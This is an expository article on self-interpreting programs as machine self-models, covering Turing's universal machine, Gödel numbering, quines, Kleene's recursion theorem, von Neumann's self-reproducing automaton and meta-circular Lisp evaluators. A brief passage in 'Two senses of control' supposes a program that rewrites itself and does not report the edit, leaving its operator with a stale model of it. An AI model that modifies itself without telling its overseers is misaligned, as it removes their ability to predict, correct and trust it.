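# Self-Interpreting Programs as Machine Self-Models, and the Limits of Self-Reference

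## Programs as data, and what a self-model is

A self-interpreting program contains a description of how programs like it run, and can use that description to run any program it receives, including itself. The idea goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given that machine's description. Lisp, a programming language of the late 1950s, gave the idea a practical form. In 3-Lisp, an experimental dialect of the 1980s, a running program could inspect and alter its own execution. In the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, a program rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. A central question in much of this work is whether such a description could give a reasoning system a usable model of itself. Theorems of mathematical logic from the 1930s onward constrain the answer by limiting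 what any such system can compute or prove about itself.

### A program is also a text

Here is a complete program in the language Python:

```
n = 3
while n > 0: n = n - 1
print(n)
```

The first line sets n to 3. The second keeps subtracting 1 from n while n is above zero. The third prints n, which is now 0.

These lines do nothing by themselves. They are thirty-five characters, not counting line breaks, and could just as well be printed on paper. *Interpreting Computer Programs*, a chapter of the online textbook *Composing Programs*, describes a Python program as "just a collection of text" until a process of interpretation computes something from it. The general term for such a text is a description, which is data that encodes a program or a machine, either as source text or as a number. An interpreter is a program that takes the description of another program and carries it out.

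An interpreter for the three lines needs a table of names and their values, and a marker for the line it has reached. On line one it finds a name, an equals sign and a numeral, so it writes 3 beside n in the table. On line two it looks up n, compares the value with 0, writes 2 in place of 3, and repeats the line until the table holds 0. On line three it looks up n again and sends the value to the screen. The interpreter has its own text and variables, and n is not one of those variables. The three lines are input to the interpreter, as a letter is input to a word processor.

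The Source Academy edition of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a standard textbook, treats a program as the plan of an abstract machine. An interpreter is then a machine that takes in a plan and behaves like the machine the plan describes. A circuit that did this for the plans of other circuits would be almost unimaginably complex, but an interpreter for a programming language is a fairly simple program.

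So the same characters are a program for the person who typed them and data for the interpreter. This fits an older distinction in philosophy between using an expression and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with two sentences. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" is about the name itself. Philosophers still dispute exactly where to draw the line, but the rough version is enough for programs, because the rules of a programming language settle which characters are quoted. In the program above, n means 3 at the start and 0 at the end, but "n" in quotation marks is a letter of the alphabet throughout. A whole program in quotation marks is text that can be counted, searched or edited. Many languages also have a built-in operation, often called eval, that runs quoted text as a program.

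Confusing use with mention causes errors about what a program knows. Changing the first line to `n = 1 + 2` preserves the program's behaviour but changes facts about its text, such as the length of the line, which grows from five characters to nine. Substitution can also fail in statements about knowledge. Source Academy's *Quotation Strings* gives the example of John, who knows that the evening star is Venus. It does not follow that he knows the morning star is Venus, although they are the same planet. By the same reasoning, a program could hold its own text without any record that the text is its own.

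### Models, and models of oneself

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Marvin Minsky defined an object A* as a model of an object A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A. He argued that without B, the definition becomes circular or relies on an unexplained notion of A's "essential features". The model is good if its answers to the questions B cares about mostly agree with the answers B would get from A itself.

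Let A be the three-line program, running on some machine, and let B be a programmer. The program's text is a model of A because B can trace it by hand and predict that A ends at 0. A note that reads "ends at 0" is also a model of A. It is much shorter and works just as well if B only wants the output, but B can't use it to find out how many times the loop runs. On this definition, completeness is useful only if someone has a question that requires it.

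Now let A and B be the same system. A self-model is a structure inside a system that the system can use to answer questions about itself. A copy of the three lines on the same disk as the running program is a model of the program for the programmer, but it is not a self-model, because the program never uses it.

Minsky described self-models in layers. A creature M has a model of the world, W*, which includes a model of itself, M*. A man can use M* to say how tall he is. To say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M* itself, so he needs M**, a model of M*. Similarly, W**, the model of W*, must contain W* in the sense that it can call W* as a subroutine, but in the ordinary sense W* can contain W**. Minsky concluded that "contained in" is too crude a notion for the parts of programs, and he admitted that he could not supply the details. He had been revising the paper since about 1954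 and never considered it finished.

His own purpose was to explain why people are confused about mind and body. He thought a person's self-model falls roughly into two parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. When asked about their nature, the person answers from M**, which represents them as having two parts. That answer is the belief that one has a mind as well as a body. Every attempt to say more is muddled because the boundary between the parts is blurred and their connections are tangled.

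Minsky explains free will in a similar way. When people examine their own minds, they recognise rules in some regions but not in others. Attributing the rest to chance does not comfort them, because they find being controlled by chance as humiliating as being controlled by laws, a resentment Minsky traced to a childhood defence against compulsion. They therefore postulate a third part, the will. It has no structure and cannot acquire any, because as soon as someone notices a regularity in it, they assign that regularity to the region of rules.

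Minsky reported no experiment, and his account explains why people hold these beliefs but leaves open whether they are true. If he was right, a purely physical creature with a divided self-model would feel sure that it had a separate mind, so the feeling is poor evidence for dualism. It isn't evidence against dualism either. He thought intelligent machines would probably be as stubborn on these matters as people are, and that the strength of their conviction would reveal only how they model themselves.

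Minsky also doubted that better science would end the division in everyday self-models. Chemistry remains a separate subject even though quantum theory underlies it, because the quantum description is too remote from chemists' problems, and he expected everyday self-models to stay divided for the same practical reason. Minsky (1984) returned to the theme with computer icons, which are meant to show how a person can use a thing, not how it works. A working self-model may likewise show more about how to use the system than about how it works.

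### Text, simulation and present state

"Self-model" can refer to several different abilities. The most modest is having one's own text, which the three-line program lacks. Minsky saw no paradox in a machine having its own text. One can construct a Turing machine, the idealised computer of Turing's 1936 paper, that prints a full description of itself and still performs as complicated a calculation as one likes. The machine computes the quotation instead of storing it whole, because a stored quotation would be part of the text and would have to quote itself. But with only its text, a program can answer only questions about text, such as whether the word "print" occurs in it.

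A system that also has an interpreter can run its own text to find out what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen. For example, a quoted copy of the three lines with the 3 changed to a 5 still prints 0 when run, after five passes through the loop. Minsky described this use of an internal description and noted that a simulated copy can itself run a simulation, to any depth, until the memory records become unmanageable.

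Neither ability gives the system information about what it is currently doing. Running the program doesn't change its text, so the text doesn't record that n is now 2. The system needs a description linked to its current state to get that information. Doyle (1978), in *Reflexive Interpreters*, called knowledge of one's own program static and knowledge of one's current goals and activities dynamic.

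Dynamic self-knowledge is more limited than static self-knowledge. Given enough memory, a machine can examine a recorded past state in full detail, but it cannot analyse every step as it takes it. The analysis consists of further steps that would also need analysis, so the machine would never get past the first. It can analyse some steps and skip others, which Minsky illustrated with a musician who has memorised the rules of notation. At first she plays very slowly, consulting the rules for each note, and can inspect each step before she takes it. With practice she plays fast and no longer consults the rules. Minsky wondered whether consciousness depends on how much of the mind's work is still done the slow way.

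### Proofs, and sentences as numbers

Running a program settles one case at a time. A simulation can establish that the three lines print 0 from a start of 3, or from a start of 5. The claim that they print 0 from every positive whole number covers infinitely many runs, so it needs a proof. From a start of 1, the loop runs once and leaves 0. If a start of k ends in 0, so does a start of k + 1, because one pass through the loop brings it down to k. Hence every positive start ends in 0.

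A reasoning system that is to find or check such arguments needs them in an exact form. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. This checking is possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there must be a mechanical way to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every sentence in its language. Provability is always relative to a particular theory, since a sentence that one theory cannot prove may be an axiom of another.

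A theory of arithmetic has sentences about numbers and, on the face of it, none about sentences. Kurt Gödel got round this in 1931 by giving every sentence a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* has a worked example. First each symbol gets a number of its own: 1 for the symbol 0, and 5 for the equals sign. The sentence "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Next one takes the prime numbers in order, raises each to the matching power, and multiplies:

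2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Every whole number above 1 breaks up into primes in only one way, so the code is reversible. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. Since 1 is the code for 0 and 2 is the code for ′ ("the next number after"), 18 stands for 0′, the theory's way of writing one. Computers do something similar when they store a program. Each character has a numerical code (the letter n is usually 110), and the whole file can be read as one very long number.

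These numbers let one arithmetical sentence mention another, as quotation marks do in English. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get numbers too. We can therefore write an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y), which holds when x is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered y. From it we can define Prov(y), which holds when such an x exists. With Prov, the theory has sentences about what it can itself prove. A machine can always check whether Prf(x, y) holds for a particular x and y, but for theories with enough arithmetic, no mechanical method can decide in every case whether Prov(y) holds.

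### McCarthy's advice taker

"Programs with Common Sense" gave an early practical reason for wanting a program to have sentences about itself. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, presented the paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published it the next year. He proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things, and that would draw the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. Lisp was partly a means of building it. McCarthy and Minsky reported at MIT that they would use the language to program the advice taker, which was to accept declarative sentences as well as commands.

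In a 2023 talk on this line of research, Byrd and Amin single out McCarthy's demand that the system be able to represent all of its own behaviours. The system must also be simple to extend and able to improve what it does. Representation comes first because nobody can advise a system about a behaviour it does not represent. Suppose someone wants the three-line program to stop at 1 instead of 0. A person with a text editor can change one character. But for the running program to take "stop at 1" as advice, it must contain a representation of its stopping rule, and the advice must be able to change that representation. Byrd and Amin contrast the beginner at chess, who improves after a few remarks from a stronger player, with game-playing programs that learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves.

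McCarthy had built nothing at that point, and one listener at the symposium said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. Byrd said in 2023 that, as far as he could tell, nobody had built an advice taker since. That is less certain now, because language models routinely take advice in ordinary English. Byrd allowed that one could argue they had some common sense, though he thought it highly debatable. McCarthy also required an advice taker to represent its own behaviour, and fluent conversation doesn't show whether language models do this.

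### Two senses of control

McCarthy's proposal involves two kinds of control, and either can easily exist without the other. Internal control is how a system steers its own reasoning and actions, such as by choosing what to try next and when to give up. External control is the ability of designers and operators to predict, limit and correct the system.

If the three-line program starts with n at a million and has a self-model that tracks its current state and that it can edit, it could detect that the loop only counts down to 0 and replace a million subtractions with the single instruction `n = 0`. This improves its internal control, but the operator, who read the program before the edit, still expects a long run. If the program reports the edit, she is better off than before, and she could also use the self-model to check which line is running and what n is at any moment. If the program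 does not report the edit, her copy of the text stops being a good model of the program, in Minsky's sense, just as the program's model of itself becomes more useful to it. Here she would be wrong only about the running time, but if the edit had mistakenly set n to 1, she would also be wrong about the output.

The advice taker was meant to serve both kinds of control with one set of representations, since an outsider can ask the system to change any behaviour it can represent. This works as long as the adviser and the system use the same description of that behaviour. But McCarthy also wanted the system to improve from its own experience, and when it changes without advice, the adviser's description becomes out of date unless someone or something tells the adviser about the change.

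## Universal machines and programs that obtain their own text

A program that takes advice about its own behaviour, as McCarthy wanted, needs a description of that behaviour that it can read. Turing showed in 1936 how a machine can act on the description of a machine. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a machine can obtain its own description, a separate problem that Turing's solution leaves open.

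### Turing's universal machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machines on a person calculating on paper. A machine has a finite number of states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol it scans determine what it prints, whether it shifts one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A table of these moves specifies the machine completely.

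The table below has two instructions. Starting in state 1 on a blank tape, the machine prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. Turing's first example prints the same figures, but it needs four instructions because it leaves every other square free for rough notes.

| State | Scans | Prints | Moves | Next state | Turing's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 | DADDCRDAA; |
| 2 | blank | 1 | right | 1 | DAADDCCRDA; |

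In the code, D followed by one or more As stands for a state, and D followed by zero or more Cs stands for a symbol, with no C for a blank, one for 0 and two for 1. L, R and N mean left, right and no move. The first line is DA (in state 1), D (scanning a blank), DC (print 0), R (move right), DAA (enter state 2). The two lines together are the machine's standard description. Turing then replaced each letter with a digit (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 4 for L, 5 for R, 6 for N) and the semicolon with 7 to get a whole number, called the description number. For this machine it is 313325311731133225317.

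The code represents each state by a number of As and each symbol by a number of Cs, so seven characters are enough to describe any machine. One fixed machine can therefore read the descriptions of machines that have many more states than it has. A description number completely determines a machine's table, but the machine's output does not determine the number. Turing pointed out that one can add a line for a situation that never arises, which changes the machine's number but not the figures it prints.

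Turing approached the universal machine through a simpler device. Suppose a machine M′ writes out, in order, the complete configurations of a machine M. A complete configuration records all the symbols on the tape, the square being scanned and the state. M′ could do this by having M's rules "written somewhere within itself" and looking them up at each step. Since the rules are then only text that M′ looks up, they can be replaced with the rules of another machine, which makes M′ into the universal machine, U.

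U's tape begins with M's standard description and a double colon. The snapshots of M follow. In each snapshot, the code for the state stands just to the left of the symbol that M is scanning. Suppose M is the two-instruction machine and has printed 0 and 1, so that it is back in state 1 and scanning a blank. With spaces added for legibility, the latest snapshot is:

```
DC DCC DA D
```

U then carries out one step of M as follows.

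1. It marks the state and scanned symbol in the snapshot, DAD.
2. It goes through the instructions from the last to the first and compares the opening letters of each with the marked ones. The second instruction opens with DAAD, which does not match. The first opens with DAD, which does.
3. In the matching instruction it marks the symbol to print and the move (DC and R) and the new state (DAA).
4. It divides the rest of the old snapshot into the symbol just left of the scanned one (DCC), whatever comes before that (DC), and whatever comes after the scanned symbol (here nothing).
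5. The instruction prints a 0, so U prints a 0 on its own tape as well. This is how its output comes to match M's.
6. It copies the marked pieces to the end of the tape to form the next snapshot.

The new snapshot is:

```
DC DCC DC DAA D
```

It describes a tape that holds 0, 1, 0, with M in state 2 and scanning a fresh blank. Only the order of the pieces shows M's movement. U writes the new state after the new symbol if M moves right, and before the neighbouring symbol if M moves left.

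U has a finite table, so it has a standard description too, and an operator can write that description on U's tape. U will then simulate U. But the operator has to supply the description, and nothing in U's table tells U's own description apart from anyone else's. In Turing's version the result is also disappointing. Every simulated machine starts on a blank tape, so the inner U looks for a description to run, finds none, and never prints a figure. To get any further, the operator would have to supply the inner machine with a description as well. (Turing himself went on to use description numbers to prove that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will print figures for ever.)

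### A program that prints itself

A program cannot store a quotation of its whole text without endless nesting, but it can compute the quotation, as Minsky pointed out. A program that prints exactly its own text in this way, without reading it from a file, is known as a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = {!r}; print(s.format(s))'; print(s.format(s))
```

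The first instruction, which ends at the second semicolon, assigns a quoted template to `s`. The characters `{!r}` mark a gap in the template. The second instruction fills that gap with the template itself and prints the result. The `!r` makes Python put quotation marks around the inserted text. The output therefore consists of `s = `, the whole template in quotation marks, and the template's remaining characters, `; print(s.format(s))`, which together reproduce the program exactly.

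The template appears twice in the output, once as quoted text and once as the code around it. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020), a physics paper that introduces self-reference with a Python quine, draws the same contrast, between a program as an active "subject" and its code as a passive "object".

Printing is only one use for the text. In the next program, t is the program's full text, and the last instruction measures it:

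```
s = 's = {!r}; t = s.format(s); print(len(t))'; t = s.format(s); print(len(t))
```

The program prints 78, the number of characters in it. One could replace `len` with any other operation on text, such as a search for the word "print" or an interpreter.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The Python programs rely on a convenient formatting command. Kleene's theorem shows that no such luck is necessary. Number all the programs of a language, and write φ_e(x) for the output of program number e on input x, if it ever produces one. Let f be any computable function of two inputs. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

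φ_e(x) = f(e, x).

The function f takes two inputs, a program text and an ordinary input x. By the theorem, some program computes f with its own text as the first input, even though the program is given only x.

The proof uses two facts, which Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, lists as standard assumptions. Every computable function has a program. And there is a computable function S that builds an input into a program: if t is a program that expects two inputs, then S(t, y) is a program that expects one, and

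φ_S(t,y)(x) = φ_t(y, x).

S does a simple editing job. It takes the text of t and adds a line that sets the first input to y.

Now consider the function that sends t and x to f(S(t, t), x). Anyone who can compute f and S can compute this, so it has a program. Call that program e₀, and let e = S(e₀, e₀). Then

φ_e(x) = φ_e₀(e₀, x) = f(S(e₀, e₀), x) = f(e, x).

The first equality holds because e is e₀ with e₀ built in as its first input. The second is the definition of e₀ with t = e₀. The third holds because S(e₀, e₀) is e, which completes the proof. The proof is the quine in other notation. Here e₀ is the template, and S(t, t) fills a template with itself, as `s.format(s)` does.

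Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short note. According to Moschovakis, some of Kleene's students once asked him how he had found the proof, and he replied that he just "fiddled around" with the assumption about S. Moschovakis suspects that similar results in the lambda calculus, another formal model of computation, had guided him.

The weaker form of the theorem guarantees only that e exists, while the stronger form also provides an algorithm that finds e from a program for f. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) likens this algorithm to a transpiler, a tool that rewrites one program as another. The algorithm takes a program that expects its own source code as an extra input and returns one that needs no such input. The paper mainly concerns groups of programs that refer to one another's code. If program A must contain the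 text of B and B must contain the text of A, typing each text into the other program leads to the same endless nesting as before. A version of the theorem for several programs at once, which the paper credits to Raymond Smullyan, produces the whole group.

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) shows how a program can compute factorials using its own text and an interpreter. Program p takes a program q and a number d. If d is 0, it returns 1. Otherwise it uses a universal program to run q on d − 1, and multiplies the answer by d. p contains no call to itself, but the recursion theorem gives a program p* that behaves like p with p* itself in place of q, and p* computes d × (d − 1) × … × 1. So a Turing machine can do recursion, although its table has no instruction for it. This can be very slow, because each level of the recursion runs in an interpreter that is itself running in an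 interpreter.

A program that can obtain its own text won't necessarily produce a useful result. Let f(e, x) be φ_e(x) + 1. The recursion theorem then gives a program that runs itself on x and adds 1 to the result. If this program halted, its output would equal itself plus 1, which is impossible, so it runs forever.

Hartley Rogers later gave the theorem a different form, which states that for any mechanical way of rewriting programs, at least one program behaves the same after the rewriting as before. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) reports that Samuel Moelius compared the versions in detail in his thesis and found Kleene's more natural and more general. Kleene's version is also the relevant one for self-models, because it states directly that a program can compute with its own text.

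### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Turing's machines only mark a tape, but von Neumann (1966) considered machines that build other machines in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. In lectures of 1949, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating in a container among a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts, which it picks up and joins together. He thought that machines above a certain size could build machines more complex than themselves, so that construction "can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). Below that size, he thought, the product would be simpler than its builder, which must hold the plan of the product as well as the equipment for carrying it out.

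*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes von Neumann's design as having a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor reads the description of any machine X and builds X. The copier duplicates a description without decoding it. The controller runs the other two in turn. Together the three parts form a machine D, whose description on a tape is written Φ(D). When D receives Φ(D), the copier makes a second Φ(D), the constructor builds a second D, and the controller attaches the new tape to the new machine.

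D must both interpret the tape and copy it. If D only interpreted it, the new machine would have no description and could not reproduce. If the description also described the tape, it would have to describe itself, and the endless nesting would return. Copying avoids the nesting because the copier handles Φ(D) as a row of marks. The quine uses its template in the same two ways: `!r` copies it, and the rest of the template supplies the working code.

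Living cells also use DNA in two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. The biologist Sydney Brenner described this design in a Web of Stories interview, in a section titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right". Erwin Schrödinger had written as though chromosomes held both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out.

According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann wanted to find the logical requirements for evolution. A stored description meets them, because the constructor carries an accidental change in Φ(D) into the offspring's body and the copier carries it into the offspring's tape. He did not regard this design as the easiest route to mere replication, which even crystals manage, and self-reproduction alone requires far less. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that Christopher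 Langton had shown that a machine can reproduce without being able to build every other machine.

Zhang and colleagues treat von Neumann's automaton, the quine and Kleene's theorem as one construction, and say that the automaton's existence follows directly from the theorem. This seems to skip a step. The theorem provides a machine that has its own description, but the automaton also needs a constructor to build the machine from that description. Designing the constructor took up most of von Neumann's effort. He worked it out on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, but left the manuscript unfinished and with errors, some of which required considerable redesign. Burks judged all the errors correctable and finished the design.

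A "universal" constructor also isn't necessarily one of the machines it can build. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports an objection that von Neumann glossed over this point by considering only machines that are initially at rest. The tape describes D as it is before it starts working, and the parent must start its offspring after building it.

### Case's robot and its mirror

Minsky had already described Kleene's theorem as a machine with its own text. In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case goes further and interprets it as a theorem about self-models. In his account, the machine makes the model outside itself. He accepts that a complete model inside the machine would have to contain a model of the model, and so on forever, and that no finite machine has room for that.

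Case pictures a robot with a transparent front, which faces a mirror and a writing board. The robot copies its reflected mechanism onto the board, correcting for the left-right reversal. The board then holds a complete low-level self-model, such as a wiring diagram or a program text, which the robot can use for any mechanical task that its builders chose in advance. In the theorem, f is that task and e is the robot. Case says on his web page *Machine Self-Reference* that a program can get the same model without a mirror, by a mechanism logically similar to the one by which single-celled organisms replicate.

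The quine suggests that the board's location matters less than the picture implies. The text t in the 78-character program is in the computer's memory while the program runs, so in an ordinary sense it is inside the running system. This causes no regress because t depicts the program and leaves out the contents of memory, just as the robot's drawing shows the robot and leaves out the board. The self-model is complete because the self is defined to exclude the memory or board that holds the model.

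In any natural programming language, a compiler can turn a program p into Case's self-modelling program e in time proportional to the length of p, and running e takes little more computation than running p. Case says programs don't need self-reference to compute everything that is computable, but he claims that it offers brevity and a strategic advantage in certain proofs. In one example, a program finds its own size s and accepts every number from 0 to H(s), where H is a computable function that may grow as fast as one likes. The program therefore correctly recognises a set far too big for any list that would fit inside it. A programmer could get the same effect by counting the characters in advance and typing in the total, so self-reference is a convenience here. Case suggests, only as a possibility, that human self-reflection evolved for similar reasons, to keep brains compact and to win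 contests for survival.

### Self-reference and if-then-else

If self-reference adds nothing to what programs can compute, it isn't obviously a distinct ability. Case and his students studied this question by treating self-reference as a control structure, a way of making new programs out of given ones. For example, the control structure if-then-else takes a test and two programs and runs one program or the other depending on the result.

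Every programming language in everyday use has a universal machine and programs that can obtain their own text. Logicians can, however, define artificial languages that can express every computable function but in which Kleene's theorem fails. Jim Royer studied such languages in a dissertation that Case supervised. *Machine Self-Reference* reports Royer's result that neither self-reference nor if-then-else can produce the other, but together they can produce every control structure. Case summarizes this as "self-knowing and decision-branching are complementary."

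Royer's result concerns the strong form of the theorem, which provides an algorithm for finding e. Case and Moelius (2011) asked whether anything complements the weak form, which guarantees that a program with the right self-knowledge exists, though there may be no general method for finding it. They proved that no property about implementing denotational control structures complements the weak form. A control structure, such as if-then-else, is denotational if its result depends only on what its component programs compute, not on how they are written. Case and Moelius then found control structures that are not denotational and do complement the weak form. Some are so close to being denotational that they proposed the name "quasi-denotational" for them.

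These theorems support the view that self-reference is a separate ingredient that branching does not provide. But the pairing with if-then-else depends on having the algorithm, and the languages that have one ingredient without the other are impractical for programming.

### What the text leaves out

Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its entire text, but the text does not record the current state of the run, such as the value of n in the countdown program. In Turing's terms, the program has its standard description but not its complete configuration. U has both for the machine it simulates. A program that simulates itself therefore also gets complete configurations, but they are those of the simulated copy, which started later and runs more slowly. Von Neumann's tape has the same limitation, since it describes a machine at rest, and Case calls the self-model a program makes by replication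 "quiescent".

A program's text also includes no description of what the code does. Case gives a program that outputs 1 if its input is an exact copy of itself and 0 for anything else. If the input is a copy with one extra line that never runs, the program outputs 0, although the two programs behave identically on every input. Comparing texts is not enough to detect when two programs do the same thing.

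Case distinguishes the low-level self-model from higher-level self-knowledge, such as a machine's knowledge that the function it computes always increases. His human example is "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time." He regards the low-level model as more basic because a powerful and correct mathematical theory with access to it may be able to prove the higher-level facts. Having the text does not guarantee that such a proof exists, and if one does, it still has to be found. People gain self-knowledge differently. As Case notes, they cannot see their own neurons, and someone who wants to know how often they are grumpy in the morning has to keep count.

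## Interpreters written in their own language

A program that has its own text still needs the rules of its language to work out what the text does. Turing's universal machine contains such rules, but they are hard to pick out in its long table of small moves. In Lisp, the rules can be written as a Lisp program that fits on a page.

### McCarthy's eval

A Lisp program is a nested list. The list `(+ x 1)` has three items, and the first names the operation to carry out on the others. The list `(lambda (x) (+ x 1))` is a function that takes an input x and returns x + 1, and `((lambda (x) (+ x 1)) 2)` applies that function to 2. Lisp also stores ordinary data in lists, so a Lisp program can take another program apart with the same operations it uses on any other list.

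McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, used this to define Lisp's rules in Lisp. His function eval takes an expression and a list of pairs. Each pair matches a name with what the name stands for, and programmers now call such a list an environment. A companion function, apply, takes a function and its inputs. In 1960 apply did little more than put quotation marks around the inputs and pass everything to eval. In later interpreters the two functions call each other, as they do in this sixteen-line evaluator in Racket, a modern dialect of Lisp:

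```
(define (my-eval exp env)
  (cond ((number? exp) exp)
        ((symbol? exp) (second (assoc exp env)))
        ((eq? (first exp) 'quote) (second exp))
        ((eq? (first exp) 'if)
         (if (my-eval (second exp) env)
             (my-eval (third exp) env)
             (my-eval (fourth exp) env)))
        ((eq? (first exp) 'lambda) (list 'closure exp env))
        (else (my-apply (my-eval (first exp) env)
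                        (map (lambda (e) (my-eval e env)) (rest exp))))))

(define (my-apply f args)
  (if (procedure? f)
      (apply f args)
      (my-eval (third (second f))
               (append (map list (second (second f)) args) (third f)))))
```

`cond` goes through its cases until a test succeeds. `my-eval` returns a number unchanged, looks a name up in the environment, and returns a quoted expression without evaluating it. For `if`, it evaluates the test and then one of the two branches. For `lambda`, it builds a closure, which records the function's text and the environment in which the function was created. Any other list is a function followed by its inputs, so `my-eval` evaluates all the items and passes the results to `my-apply`.

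If the function is built into Racket, such as addition, `my-apply` uses Racket to run it. Otherwise, `my-apply` adds the inputs to the closure's environment and calls `my-eval` on the function's body.

Here is how the evaluator handles `((lambda (x) (+ x 1)) 2)`, starting from an environment that only pairs `+` with Racket's addition.

1. `my-eval` receives the whole list. The first item is another list, so none of the special cases fits and the `else` case applies.
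2. `my-eval` evaluates `(lambda (x) (+ x 1))` and returns a closure.
3. `my-eval` evaluates 2 and returns 2.
4. `my-apply` receives the closure and the list `(2)`. It pairs x with 2, puts the pair at the front of the closure's environment, and passes the body, `(+ x 1)`, to `my-eval`.
5. `my-eval` evaluates the three items of the body and gets Racket's addition, 2 and 1.
6. `my-apply` receives the addition and the list `(2 1)`, and Racket returns 3.

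In step 4 the evaluator could have replaced x with 2 in the text of the body, without any environment. McCarthy first tried substitution in his 1959 memo, *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine*. The method failed when a quoted expression contained the name of an input, because it confused mentioning the name with using it. For example, `((lambda (x) (quote x)) 2)` should return the symbol x, but substitution turns the body into `(quote 2)`, which returns 2. McCarthy issued a correction in March 1959 that exempted quoted text from substitution. The 1960 paper switched to the list of pairs, which leaves the text unchanged.

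A small change to an evaluator can produce a different language. `my-apply` evaluates a function's body in the environment where the program created the function, whereas McCarthy's eval used the environment where the function is called. Suppose y is 1 where a program creates `(lambda (x) (+ x y))` and 10 where it applies that function to 2. The Racket evaluator returns 3, but under McCarthy's rule it would return 12.

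Guy Steele and Gerald Sussman, who had created the Lisp dialect Scheme in 1975, studied such choices by building interpreters. *The Art of the Interpreter* (Steele and Sussman, 1978) presents a series of interpreters, each a small modification of an earlier one, and compares the programming styles they allow. Part of the series retraces the history of Lisp. Steele and Sussman found McCarthy's rule, which programmers call dynamic scoping, unsuitable for building self-contained functions, although it had other uses.

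### What the evaluator borrows

Reynolds coined the word "meta-circular" in *Definitional Interpreters for Higher-Order Programming Languages* (a 1972 conference paper, republished in 1998) for an interpreter that defines each feature of a language using the same feature of the language it is written in. `my-eval` defines `if` using Racket's `if`, and `my-apply` defines how built-in functions are applied by applying them in Racket. The evaluator still runs correctly because Racket already has a working `if`, but the circularity makes it a weaker explanation of the language. Someone who wrongly believes that `if` picks the second branch when the test succeeds could read all sixteen lines without discovering the mistake.

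Reynolds considered this problem easy to fix, since one can define the basic operations in ordinary mathematics. He took more seriously the questions that the text of a meta-circular interpreter leaves open, particularly when a function's inputs are evaluated. Call by value evaluates the inputs before applying the function, while call by name evaluates an input only when the function needs it. The difference matters if evaluating an input never finishes. For example, `((lambda (f) (f f)) (lambda (f) (f f)))` applies a function to itself forever. If L stands for that expression, then `((lambda (x) 1) L)` gives 1 under call by name, because the function ignores its input, but never gives an answer under call by value.

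Racket uses call by value, so it computes the inputs of `my-apply`, including the value of L, before it runs `my-apply`. The interpreted language therefore uses call by value too. The sixteen lines of code don't specify this, and in a host language with call by name, the same lines would be an interpreter for a call-by-name language.

Reynolds removed the dependence by giving `my-eval` a third input, a function that receives the result and carries on from there. He called this function a continuation. For a function with one input, the `else` case becomes:

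```
(my-eval (first exp) env
  (lambda (f) (my-eval (second exp) env
    (lambda (a) (my-apply f a k)))))
```

This evaluates the function, then the input, then applies the function to the input and passes the result to k, the continuation of the whole expression. The order is now explicit in the interpreter's text, so it is the same in every host language. Continuations also make it possible to add jumps from one part of a program to another. Reynolds knew of no straightforward way to extend the meta-circular version to support them.

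In a further version he replaced the continuations with records, so that the remaining work became a list of instructions such as "evaluate the input, then apply the function". He thought this interpreter was clearer than the first in the sense that it depended less on the subtleties of the host language, though it was also longer and, in that sense, less clear.

Reynolds (1998) was harsher in *Definitional Interpreters Revisited*, writing that a meta-circular interpreter is "not really a definition" because it is trivial for readers who understand the host language and ambiguous for everyone else. He quoted a 1972 letter from Jim Morris, who called defining features in terms of themselves a fad, though Morris allowed that such an interpreter displays a simple universal function for its language. Reynolds also recalled that McCarthy's definition had greatly helped him learn Lisp, although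 he had not relied on it alone.

### The evaluator as a self-model

A Racket program that carries the evaluator's text as data, along with its own, has a short account of the rules by which programs like it run. It can simulate itself and look up what happens to a list that begins with `lambda`. But Reynolds's objection applies here too, because the program cannot determine from the evaluator's sixteen lines whether its inputs are evaluated before they are needed. It could determine this from the version with continuations, so a program can answer more questions about itself when its self-model relies less on the host language.

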